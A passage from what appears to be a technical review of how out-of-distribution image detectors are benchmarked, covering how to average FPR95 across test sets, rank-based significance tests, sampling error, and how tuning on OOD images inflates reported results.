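Readers still need a summary, because testing 21 detectors on 14 sets gives 294 values of FPR95 for a single backbone, and few people could choose a detector by looking through them all. An average also reflects the size of each difference, which a count of wins does not. KNN beats MSP by 2.5 points on the plants and by 43.6 points on Textures, and it would be odd to treat those as equal successes.

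Bitterwolf and colleagues accept this and use the mean over NINCO's 64 classes as their main summary. They ask researchers to also publish the results for each class and their distribution, and they consider an improvement on most classes stronger evidence than an improvement in the mean alone.

A fixed average also makes it harder to pick favourable test sets. Park and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet-1K, and a different one had the lowest FPR95 on each of the five sets: plain FOLD on SSB-hard, FOLD-A on NINCO, ASH on the plants, ViM on Textures and AutoFOLD-A on OpenImage-O. If researchers could report whichever set they liked, they could present any of these five detectors as the state of the art. Tajwar and colleagues objected to much the same practice, in which researchers introduce a method and test it on a selection of dataset pairs.

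This protection depends on fixing the suite before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, researchers can choose favourable sets for the average, and they can often find a respectable reason for the choice. For example, about a quarter of the images in Textures show ImageNet classes, which is a good reason to leave it out. Park and colleagues kept it, but leaving it out would have moved FOLD-A from third place to first.

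## How should results from several test sets be combined?

The equal-weight average of FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector would accept as ID if every test set supplied the same number of images. This is because the threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for every test set. Averages of best-threshold errors or of ranks can't be interpreted this way, and using either can change which detector comes first.

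### Equal weights and pooling

Suppose that OOD images arrive one at a time and that each comes from one of $m$ test sets, all equally likely. An image from set $i$ passes with probability $\text{FPR}_i$, so the probability that the next image passes is

$$P[S(x) \geq \lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{m}\, P[S(x) \geq \lambda \mid \text{set } i] = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{FPR}_i$$

AUROC can be averaged in the same way, because it is also a probability for a randomly drawn OOD image. So can detection error at 95% TPR, which is half of FPR95, plus a constant. AUPR cannot, because precision depends nonlinearly on FPR. The version of FPR95 that treats OOD images as positives cannot either, because its threshold differs between test sets.

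Pooling merges all the images into one set, which makes the weights proportional to the numbers of images $n_i$:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, \text{FPR}_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ on EVA02-L accepted 5.8% of the 17,632 images in OpenImage-O and 16.9% of the 5,879 images in NINCO. The equal-weight average is about 11.4%, but pooling the images gives 8.6% because three quarters of them come from OpenImage-O.

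Both numbers are correct, but they are for different mixtures of images. The pooled mixture is harder to justify because the size of a test set depends on how many images its builders could find and check, which is unrelated to what a deployed detector will encounter.

Pooling can also reverse a ranking. In the five OpenOOD v1.5 results that Park and colleagues report for a ResNet-50, KNN's mean FPR95 is 8.3 points lower than MSP's. Merging the five sets at full size puts MSP slightly ahead, with an FPR95 of 64.0% against KNN's 64.8%, because more than half of the merged images come from SSB-hard, where MSP does better. Around 40% of SSB-hard images show ImageNet classes.

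The same choice arises within a single test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues average over NINCO's 64 classes, whereas Rozumnyi and colleagues weight each image equally, so classes with more images have more influence on their result. Across test sets, averaging the near-OOD and far-OOD means of OpenOOD v1.5 gives each of the two near sets a weight of one quarter and each of the three far sets a weight of one sixth.

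### Best-threshold errors do not average

Suppose the scores of ID images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every image in one OOD set scores 0.1, and every image in another scores 0.6. The table gives the detection error at the two relevant thresholds.

| Threshold | ID images rejected | Error, set at 0.1 | Error, set at 0.6 | Error, equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 55% | 30% |
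| Just above 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The best-threshold error is 5% for the set at 0.1 and 30% for the set at 0.6, an average of 17.5%. But no single threshold has an error below 30% on the equal mixture. Within each row, the error on the mixture is the average of the errors on the two sets. The 17.5% average combines errors from different rows, and a deployed detector can use only one threshold at a time.

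Writing $e_i(\lambda)$ for the error on set $i$, the general rule is

$$\min_\lambda \frac{1}{m}\sum_i e_i(\lambda) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min_\lambda e_i(\lambda)$$

The average of best-threshold errors is therefore never higher than the error with one threshold for both sets, and it is too low for detectors that need a different threshold for each set. Suppose a second detector gives the same ID scores but scores every image from both OOD sets at 0.4. Its best-threshold error is 20% on each set and on the mixture. The original detector has a lower average, 17.5%, but it misclassifies 30% of the images when one threshold is used for both sets, compared with 20% for the second detector.

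The remedy is to mix the sets first and then look for the best threshold. For AUROC or FPR95 the order makes no difference.

When the best detector is chosen separately for each test set, the average is not the error of any single detector. For example, Rozumnyi and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 21.2% for EVA02-L over 14 test sets, using whichever of the 21 detectors did best on each set. That figure is useful for comparing backbones because it indicates how well out-of-distribution inputs can be detected from their outputs and features.

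### Tables, worst cases and curves

A table of results for each test set lets readers apply their own weights, which they cannot do if a paper reports only the mean. Reweighting works only if each row gives one detector's results on all the sets. A table does not rank the detectors, and readers who do not know what images to expect still have to choose weights.

Reporting the worst set avoids choosing weights. Whatever the weights are, the overall rate cannot exceed the largest of the individual rates:

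$$\sum_i w_i\, \text{FPR}_i \leq \max_i \text{FPR}_i$$

The guarantee covers any mixture of images like those in the test sets, but not other kinds of image. Ranking detectors by their worst set can also make the ranking depend on a single set. All seven detectors in the earlier table of results from Park and colleagues do worst on SSB-hard, so this method ranks them on SSB-hard alone. MSP then moves from last place to second, behind ASH. SSB-hard is a poor basis for the ranking because of its contamination.

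If Fi-ImageNet-1k were added to a suite, its 655 images would probably be the hardest test set. For all eight backbones in the main comparison of Rozumnyi and colleagues, the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached was 7.1 to 18.2 points higher on this set than on any other.

Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed a graph that shows the whole distribution. For each value $x$, it plots $F(x)$, the share of OOD classes on which the detector's FPR95 is at most $x$. A good detector's curve rises early, because it has a low error on most classes. The mean is still visible as the area above the curve:

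$$\text{mean FPR95} = \int_0^1 \left[1 - F(x)\right] dx$$

Detectors A and B from the previous section have the same mean, 30%, but different curves. A has an FPR95 of at most 20% on two of the four test sets, while B exceeds 20% on all four. At a limit of 30%, A still meets the limit on only two sets, but B meets it on three. The curves cross, so the better detector depends on how much error an operator can tolerate.

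With four test sets the curve has only four steps, so it is better suited to NINCO's 64 classes. Its main weakness is that it does not show which classes a detector fails on. Two detectors can have identical curves even if one fails on seals and the other on doughnuts, so the results for individual classes are still needed.

Counting failed unit tests, using the 10% limit that Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest, reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. A simple detector based on the cosine similarity between an image's features and the class means failed several tests on only seven of the 26 networks, far fewer than ViM or Mahalanobis.

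A count of failed tests doesn't show how badly a detector fails. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, MSP accepted 13.5% of the images in one unit test and ViM accepted every image in another, yet each counts as one failure. Results near the limit also depend partly on chance. Each test has 400 images, so the measured rate for a detector with a true rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and could easily fall above or below the limit.

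The 10% limit makes sense for black frames, which any detector should reject, but not for photographs. In the OpenOOD v1.5 comparison by Park and colleagues, no detector would meet the limit on any of the five sets. ViM comes closest, with 10.51% on Textures.

### Ranks instead of percentages

Another option is to rank the detectors on each set and average the ranks. This addresses the problem in the previous section, where Textures had far more influence than SSB-hard because detectors differ more on Textures. The ranks run from first to last on every set, however much the detectors differ. Demšar recommended rank-based tests for comparing classifiers in general in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, and researchers have since applied them to OOD detectors.

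However, ranks ignore the size of the gaps between detectors and depend on which other detectors are compared. The next table shows both effects using the same results from Park and colleagues. It gives the mean ranks of MSP and KNN over the five sets, where 1 is the best possible rank.

| Detectors compared | MSP | KNN | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP and KNN only | 1.6 | 1.4 | KNN |
| ASH, ReAct and ViM added | 4.0 | 4.0 | tie |
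| FOLD-A and AutoFOLD-A added as well | 5.6 | 6.0 | MSP |

MSP and KNN have the same results in every row. KNN has the lower FPR95 on three of the five sets and the lower mean, but adding five more detectors to the comparison puts MSP ahead. Most of the change comes from SSB-hard, where MSP leads by 8.9 points. Four of the added detectors fall within that gap, so MSP ranks five places above KNN. On Textures, KNN leads by 43.6 points, but only ReAct falls in between, so KNN ranks just two places above MSP.

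The last step in the table comes from adding two versions of one new method. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) warn of a related problem, in which a researcher compares a new algorithm and weaker variants of it with an established rival. When the rival wins on a dataset, it finishes one place ahead of the new algorithm, but when it loses, the variants may finish ahead of it too. If two variants always do, the new algorithm gains three places for each win and loses one for each defeat, so it gets the better mean rank if it wins on more than a quarter of the datasets.

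A study can avoid this by comparing detectors two at a time and counting wins for each pair, as Tajwar and colleagues did. The result for one pair then does not depend on other detectors, although counting wins still ignores the size of the gaps.

### The Friedman test and groups of tied detectors

Differences in mean rank can arise by chance, and the Friedman test checks for this. Suppose that $k$ detectors run in $N$ blocks, where a block is a setting in which every detector is tested, such as one network with one OOD set. Let $\bar R_j$ be the mean rank of detector $j$. If all the detectors were equally good, every mean rank should be close to $(k+1)/2$. The test measures how far they are from that value:

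$$Q = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_j \left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A large $Q$ shows that at least some of the detectors differ, but not which ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, then use Conover's test to compare the detectors in pairs, and look for groups in which no two detectors differ significantly.

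The worked example compares six detectors on 15 blocks, which come from three training methods with five runs each. The task is to detect misclassified CIFAR-10 images, but the procedure is the same for OOD images. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the softmax output. The learned confidence is an extra output trained for the purpose, CTM compares the features with each class's weights, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes.

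| Detector | Mean rank | No significant difference from |
|---|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 | learned confidence |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 | GEN, MSP |
| MSP | 3.07 | learned confidence, CTM |
| CTM | 3.93 | MSP, fDBD |
| fDBD | 4.60 | CTM |
| Energy | 5.53 | none |

Here $Q$ is about 46.2, which would be extremely unlikely if the detectors were equally good ($p < 10^{-8}$). Conover's test then asks how large a gap in mean rank has to be. Its standard error for the difference between two mean ranks is

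$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\left(A - N\sum_j \bar R_j^2\right)}{N(N-1)(k-1)}}$$

where $A$ is the sum of all the squared ranks. The term in brackets measures how much the order of the detectors changes from block to block, and it is zero if the order is always the same. In this example, the standard error is 0.44, so a gap has to exceed about 0.87 to be significant at the 5% level. The gap between the learned confidence and MSP falls just short, and the gap of 0.93 between fDBD and energy is just large enough.

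Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier print a different standard error, $\sqrt{k(k+1)/(6N)}$, which belongs to the older mean-ranks test. With it, the required gap would be 1.34, and fDBD and energy would tie. Only Conover's formula reproduces the groups they report.

Ties between detectors are not transitive. GEN ties with the learned confidence, which ties with MSP, but GEN is significantly better than MSP. Groups of tied detectors therefore overlap, and with many detectors they are hard to find by eye. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treat each detector as a point, connect the pairs that don't differ significantly, and use an algorithm to find every group of fully connected points that can't be enlarged. They report the group with the best average rank, which here consists of GEN and the learned confidence.

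Reporting a group of joint winners is more honest than naming a single winner with a tiny lead, but the size of the group depends on several choices. In their main experiments, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors, or 231 pairs. At the 5% level, about 12 pairs would appear to differ even if all the detectors were equally good. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons raised the average size of the top group from 2.8 to 5.0 detectors across 48 combinations of training data, network type and distance of the OOD sets. The corrected group always included the original one, but the two were identical in only 14 of the 48 combinations. There is therefore stronger evidence for including a detector in the top group than for excluding one.

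The choice of measure also affects how many detectors tie for the top. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly used AUGRC, which averages the risk of accepting a wrong answer over all thresholds. In a rerun with 20 of the detectors, the top group averaged 2.5 detectors by AUGRC and 4.1 by FPR95. The AUGRC winner was also in the top FPR95 group in 83% of cases, so FPR95 mostly added ties rather than changing the winner.

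The choice of OOD sets and how they are grouped also affect which detectors come out on top. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight detectors in the top group when they divided the sets into near and far. With three levels of distance and a somewhat different selection of sets, a single detector won at the middle level and two others tied at the far level. A long list of ties can therefore occur because the blocks mix situations with different winners, even when the detectors are not interchangeable.

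### Problems with tests on ranks

The result of a significance test on the mean ranks of two algorithms can depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues show this with two algorithms on 20 datasets. The first has an accuracy of 50% on ten datasets and 80% on the other ten, while the second has 80% on the first ten and 50% on the rest. Compared alone, they are exactly tied, with a p-value of 1. When three more algorithms are added, the mean ranks of the original two differ by 1.5, and the test finds the difference significant.

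Including other algorithms in a comparison can also make the mean-ranks test miss a real difference between two of them. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues compared two algorithms whose average performance differed by 1.5 standard deviations. Across 20 datasets, a simple test based on the number of wins detected the difference 94% of the time. The mean-ranks test detected it only 4.6% of the time when the pool included three much better algorithms. Those three always took the top places, so they didn't change the gap in rank between the original two, but they raised the gap that the test required.

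Real classifiers behaved in the same way. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate version on 54 datasets. They repeated the comparison with each of the ten possible pairs of the five other classifiers in their study added to the ranking. Under the mean-ranks test, the difference between the two naive Bayes versions was significant in seven cases and not in the other three.

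Conover's test uses a different standard error, but it also starts from ranks among all the detectors, so the same criticism applies. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared, with a correction for the number of pairs. The sign test counts wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also partly accounts for the size of the differences by ranking them from smallest to largest. In the naive Bayes comparison, it gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers were present.

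With the five test sets of a typical ImageNet suite, neither the sign test nor Wilcoxon's test can show a significant difference between two detectors at the 5% level. If the detectors are equally good, the probability that one of them wins on all five sets is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6.25%. ASH beats ReAct on all five OpenOOD v1.5 sets, for example, but the difference is not significant. At least six sets are needed, and more after correcting for comparisons between many pairs of detectors.

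Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier get more blocks by repeating the experiment with different training runs and methods. Repetition shows whether a result holds for other networks of the same kind, but it adds no new kinds of unfamiliar image. Their main analysis also treats AUGRC and a closely related measure, AURC, as separate blocks. Both are computed from the same scores on the same images, so they provide less evidence than two independent blocks would.

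### How accurate is FPR95?

FPR95 on a test set is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from the number of images. If the true rate is $p$ and the test uses $n$ independently drawn images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The limit applies at $p = 50\%$, where the error is largest. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

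| Images | Example | Largest standard error (points) | Largest 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | an average NINCO class | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 655 | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 1.95 | 3.8 |
| 5,879 | all of NINCO | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 49,000 | SSB-hard | 0.23 | 0.4 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the formula by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 larger sets, with eight backbones. The mean FPR95 over the samples was always within 0.13 points of the full-set value. The variation between samples matched the formula to within 0.10 points, after correcting for sampling from a finite set. A small test set therefore makes FPR95 noisier, but not systematically higher or lower.

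Samples of 655 images ranked the 21 detectors in nearly the same order as the full sets, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95. They are less reliable for identifying the best detector. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the top two were at most 2.8 points apart on each of the eight backbones, which is not much more than the standard error.

Comparing two separate confidence intervals can be misleading, though, because both detectors see the same images and often make the same mistakes. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If $b$ is the share that only one detector accepts and $c$ the share that only the other accepts, the difference in FPR95 is $b-c$, and its standard error is

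$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 655 images, the standard error of the difference is at most 1.2 points if the detectors disagree on 10% of the images, and at most 2.5 points if they disagree on 40%. Researchers rarely need to guess this rate, since anyone with the scores can count the disagreements.

For an equal-weight average over $m$ sets, the sampling errors combine as

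$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_i \text{SE}_i^2}$$

Over the five OpenOOD v1.5 sets at full size, this is at most 0.23 points, compared with 0.17 points for the pooled result. Pooling is slightly more precise, but the gain is too small to justify weighting the sets by size.

These formulas leave out the error in the threshold, which is estimated from a finite number of ID images. With 48,365 images, as in the study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the true TPR at the chosen threshold has a standard error of about 0.1 points. The resulting error in FPR95 can be several times larger if many OOD images score close to the threshold. Because every test set uses the same threshold, this error shifts all the results in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove it.

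### Variation between test sets and training runs

Adding images of the same kinds reduces sampling error but doesn't show how a detector will handle other kinds. A detector tends to get photographs of one species right or wrong together, so for estimating its performance on new classes similar to NINCO's, the effective sample size is closer to NINCO's 64 classes than to its 5,879 images. Using 64 raises the largest possible standard error from 0.65 points to $1/(2\sqrt{64})$, or 6.25 points.

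The choice of test sets adds further uncertainty. KNN leads MSP by a mean of 8.3 points over five sets, with a standard error of less than half a point from the sampling of images. But its leads on the individual sets range from −8.9 to 43.6 points, with a standard deviation of 20.5. If the five sets were a random sample of possible test sets, the mean lead would have a standard error of $20.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 9 points, and could easily be due to chance. This figure is only a rough guide, because benchmark builders chose the sets for convenience or difficulty, not at random. It is still a better guide than the image-sampling error to whether KNN would beat MSP on a sixth set.

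Training adds variation of its own. Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds give different values of FPR95. If those values have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the total standard error for a result from one network is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ of 2 points, for example, testing on 49,000 images instead of 655 lowers the largest possible total from 2.8 to 2.0 points. Only training more networks can lower it further. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used five seeds for each of their main configurations, which is practical with small images. ImageNet studies usually test a single downloaded network per architecture, so they can't measure how much its results would change if it were retrained, however many test images they use.

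## Does tuning on out-of-distribution images inflate the results?

Tuning can greatly inflate a detector's results if it fits many weights on images from the same source as the test images. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set is much safer and caused no measurable inflation in the most thorough experiment so far. Most published ImageNet detectors tune only one or two constants, so the worst figures below don't apply to them.

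### Where the constants come from

ODIN has two constants, the temperature and the size of the perturbation to the pixels. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues tried 10 temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes on 1,000 of its images, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and then tested ODIN on the rest. This procedure yields a separate perturbation size for every OOD set, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, but a deployed detector can use only one.

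Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on one OOD set and tested it on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". That was mostly true for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The exception was a set of cropped scene photographs, where ODIN's FPR95 was 8.1% after tuning on the same set and 13.8% after tuning on any other, still far below MSP's 39.3%. With a Wide ResNet, ODIN's FPR95 on the same scenes was 21.8% after tuning on them and up to 31.3% after tuning on another set, against 35.0% for MSP. Tuning on a different set therefore reduced ODIN's improvement over MSP from 13.2 points to as little as 3.7.

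The full Mahalanobis detector has more to fit because it combines distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues set the layer weights by logistic regression on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD sets. They also tried replacing the OOD images with adversarial ones, which are ID images altered to mislead the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD set, this raised the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN's rose from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than MSP's 79.7%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 rose only from 9.2% to 10.4%. Adversarial images may be poor substitutes for house numbers, so these increases can't be attributed to inflation alone.

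*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) also found that both detectors' results depend on which OOD set the researcher assumes for tuning.

ReAct needs a percentile to set the level of its cap, and ASH needs one to set the share of activations it removes. A researcher can choose each percentile by trying a few values on some OOD images, but has to decide where those images should come from.

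### Tuning on one source and testing on another

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed using three datasets instead of two. Its method fits a detector on ID images and one outlier set, tests it on ID images and a different outlier set, and averages the results over all combinations. One of the detectors tested was a network trained directly to separate ID images from the first outlier set. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sources, but its average accuracy fell to 68% with outliers from a third, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN did best overall but averaged less than 80%. In general, the detectors with the most freedom to fit the first outlier set lost the most accuracy.

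The images in these tests were small, at most 96 pixels wide. Shafaei and colleagues also chose each threshold using the first outlier set, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the loss, even where the detector still ranked the images well.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate validation images for tuning. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues pair 5,000 held-out ImageNet images with 1,763 from OpenImage-O, choose the constant with the best AUROC on them, and use it for every test set. They criticise earlier work, including the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers, for tuning on test samples, although ODIN tuned on different images from the same sets as its test images. OpenOOD's separation is also incomplete, because the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the five test sets.

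ODIN did much worse in OpenOOD than in its own paper, where it had beaten MSP on every CIFAR-10 comparison. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC for ODIN of 82.87% on near-OOD and 87.96% on far-OOD, compared with 88.03% and 90.73% for MSP. Tuning is probably not the main reason, since tuning on other sets had made ODIN only slightly worse on the DenseNet. Zhang and colleagues used a different network, and they left out the resized images from the original test because obvious artefacts made them too easy to detect.

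### Holding out a whole dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the inflation directly. They tested 11 public ImageNet-1K checkpoints on the five OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. They also trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, three times each, and tested the resulting models on six OOD sets.

They split the ID images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD set $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Let $f_X$ be the score that results from fitting on the ID images in $A$ and the OOD images in $X$, and let $\text{AUROC}_t$ be the AUROC on $B$ and $t_b$. Write $R_t$ for the first halves of all the OOD sets other than $t$, merged together. The two protocols are

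$$w(t) = \text{AUROC}_t\left[f_{t_a}\right] \qquad\qquad h(t) = \text{AUROC}_t\left[f_{R_t}\right]$$

In the within protocol, $w(t)$, the fit uses half of the OOD set that will test it. In the hold-out protocol, $h(t)$, it uses halves of all the other OOD sets instead. Both protocols test on the same images, $B$ and $t_b$, and neither fits on any image that it tests. Inflation is the average gap over the collection $T$ of OOD sets:

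$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left[ w(t) - h(t) \right]$$

If Textures is the test set, for example, the within protocol fits on other Textures images, while the hold-out protocol fits on SSB-hard, NINCO, the plants and OpenImage-O.

For comparison, Lee and Kang needed a score that fits nothing to OOD images. They start from the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ between an image's normalised features and the class means, and compare how much the distances vary with the smallest of them. With the sign arranged so that ID images score higher, this score, VarRatio, is

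$$S_{\text{VarRatio}} = \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c - \log \min_c d_c$$

Their simplest fitted detector combines the same two quantities, using one constant to weight the variance. Larger fits combine 13 summary scores, such as the energy and the distance to the nearest class, or use all the penultimate-layer features. The linear fits are ridge discriminants, which penalise large weights. The table gives mean AUROC in percent and inflation in percentage points.

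| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| One constant, tuned on the test set's other half | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 13 scores, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 scores, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
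| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 7.68 | 94.21 | 74.54 | 19.67 |

Under the within protocol, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by 9.78 points on ImageNet, but its lead shrinks to 2.52 points when the test images come from a new source. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14, so someone who relied on the within protocol would replace VarRatio with a worse detector.

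The differences are even larger in FPR95. The linear fit on all features rises from 4.98% to 35.32% on ImageNet, which corresponds to a rise in detection error from 5.0% to 20.2%. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 rises from 26.20% to 79.84%, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio.

This isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its training images. Lee and Kang varied the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 while using the same 13 scores on ImageNet. AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36% in the within protocol but fell slightly, from 90.15% to 89.81%, in the hold-out protocol.

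### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

A fit succeeds in the within protocol if it uses any feature that separates the OOD set from ImageNet. Photographs of plants, for instance, might share a background colour or resemble one particular flower class. Such a feature is just as common in the held-out half of the plant images, so the fit also succeeds there, even though the feature may be useless for detecting textures.

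For a linear score, the inflation has a simple geometric form. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the mean of the ID features to the mean of OOD set $t$, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average displacement of the other OOD sets. If all the groups have the same covariance, and lengths and angles are measured relative to it, the two protocols differ in how far apart they place the ID and OOD scores by

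$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose an OOD set lies 3 units from the ID images, where one unit is one standard deviation of the scores. Fitting on that set gives an AUROC of 98.3%. Fitting on the other OOD sets gives 97.2% if $\cos\theta_t$ is 0.9, but only 85.6% if it is 0.5.

Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet backbone, the rank correlation between this prediction and the measured gap was 0.973. Lee and Kang suggest that practitioners could use the formula to spot inflation without running the hold-out test. That would save some computation, but calculating the angle still requires images from more than one OOD set.

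The ImageNet results also suggest that the linear fit recognises datasets. A mean AUROC of 98.91% over five sets requires at least 94.5% on SSB-hard. But 41.6% of the SSB-hard images in the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed ImageNet classes. A perfect detector that treated those images like ordinary ID images would have an AUROC of $1 - 0.416/2$, or about 79%. Many of those images also show an unfamiliar object, which may explain some of the gap, but a score this high suggests that the fit also uses some other difference between SSB-hard and ImageNet.

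### Sorted and unsorted distances

To find out what kind of information causes the inflation, Lee and Kang compared two linear fits. Both use an image's distances to all the classes and the squared length of its transformed feature vector. The first takes the distances in a fixed class order, so it can give a weight to the distance from a particular class, such as daisies or zebras. The second takes them sorted from smallest to largest, so it can use the distance to the nearest class but not the identity of that class.

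| Distances | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| In class order | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

With the distances in class order, inflation was 8.33 points on ImageNet and 16.83 on CIFAR-100. Sorting the distances reduced it to 3.11 and 6.83, and lowered it on all 17 backbones. This supports the idea that the fit learns which known classes a particular OOD set resembles.

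The control is imperfect because the two fits differ in more than whether they can identify classes. Sorting the distances hides the class names, but it also lets a linear fit use the smallest distance directly, which no weighted sum of unsorted distances can do.

More inflation doesn't always mean a worse detector. On ImageNet, the fit with distances in class order still had the higher mean AUROC on new sources. This reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the strength of the ridge penalty in advance, but their claim about inflation held in both cases.

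Inflation also depends on how many OOD sets the hold-out protocol can use. With distances in class order, inflation was 13.65 points when fitting on one other ImageNet OOD set and 8.33 when fitting on all four. It was still falling at four sets, so a larger and more varied collection might reduce it further, but two benchmarks aren't enough to tell how far.

### Which published results are affected?

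The study makes a strong case against fitting a classifier on OOD features and then reporting its result on the same OOD set as performance on unknown images. The objection applies less strongly to any method that learns to combine several scores this way. Lee and Kang didn't test the layer weights of the original Mahalanobis detector. The nearest equivalents in their study, linear fits on four and eight scores, inflated results by 1.2 and 1.7 points on ImageNet and by 2.5 and 4.5 points on CIFAR-100.

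Choosing one constant separately for each test set, much as the ODIN paper did with two constants, is a smaller problem, but it can still affect rankings. In the experiment, it understated FPR95 by 2.03 points on ImageNet. An advantage of that size could easily decide which detector came first in the comparison by Park and colleagues, where the top three were only 0.22 points apart. It would be too small to explain ASH's 5.4-point lead over ReAct.

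OpenOOD's practice caused little or no inflation in Lee and Kang's experiment. When they chose the constant on OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and on TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100, mean AUROC differed by at most 0.02 points from the result of tuning on the other test sets. No ImageNet backbone changed by more than 0.28 points. But there was hardly any gain to inflate, since the tuned detector reached 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, against 89.13% and 80.84% for VarRatio. The experiment also covers only one constant in one detector, and OpenImage-O was again one of the test sets.

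Two studies of the same ResNet-50 allow a rough check on ReAct and KNN. Zhang and colleagues chose the detectors' constants on validation images, while Lee and Kang deliberately used the constants that worked best on the test sets. Averaged over the five sets, ReAct's AUROC was 87.15% with the validation constant and 86.90% with the test-set constant, and KNN's was 82.55% and 82.42%. Lee and Kang's AUROC is about 0.4 points lower even for MSP, which has no constant. After adjusting for that difference, choosing constants on the test sets raised AUROC by less than half a point. The comparison doesn't cover ASH, but it makes it unlikely that tuning explains the large differences between detectors on this network.

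Detectors such as MSP have no constants to tune on OOD images. Researchers can still fit a new score without constants to the test sets by trying many formulas on them and publishing the one that works. No validation split can correct for choices that a paper doesn't report. Lee and Kang cite a rule that researchers should disclose any choice they made using the test source. The rule comes from domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that must work on new sources of data.

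### Tuning without OOD images

Choosing constants from ID data alone would avoid the problem. *Generalized ODIN* sets the perturbation size this way, and also changes how the network is trained. In the ResNet-50 results of Zhang and colleagues, it scored about the same as MSP on far-OOD (85.51% against 85.23%) but worse on near-OOD (70.77% against 76.02%).

Another option is to make artificial OOD images, such as the adversarial ones that Lee and colleagues used. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) notes that someone still has to decide how to generate these images, for example how strongly to alter them, which adds another constant to tune. Its method retrains the classifier on subsets of the known classes, so the omitted classes can stand in for unknown ones. When Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied by a factor of ten depending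 on which classes they left out, and the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio.

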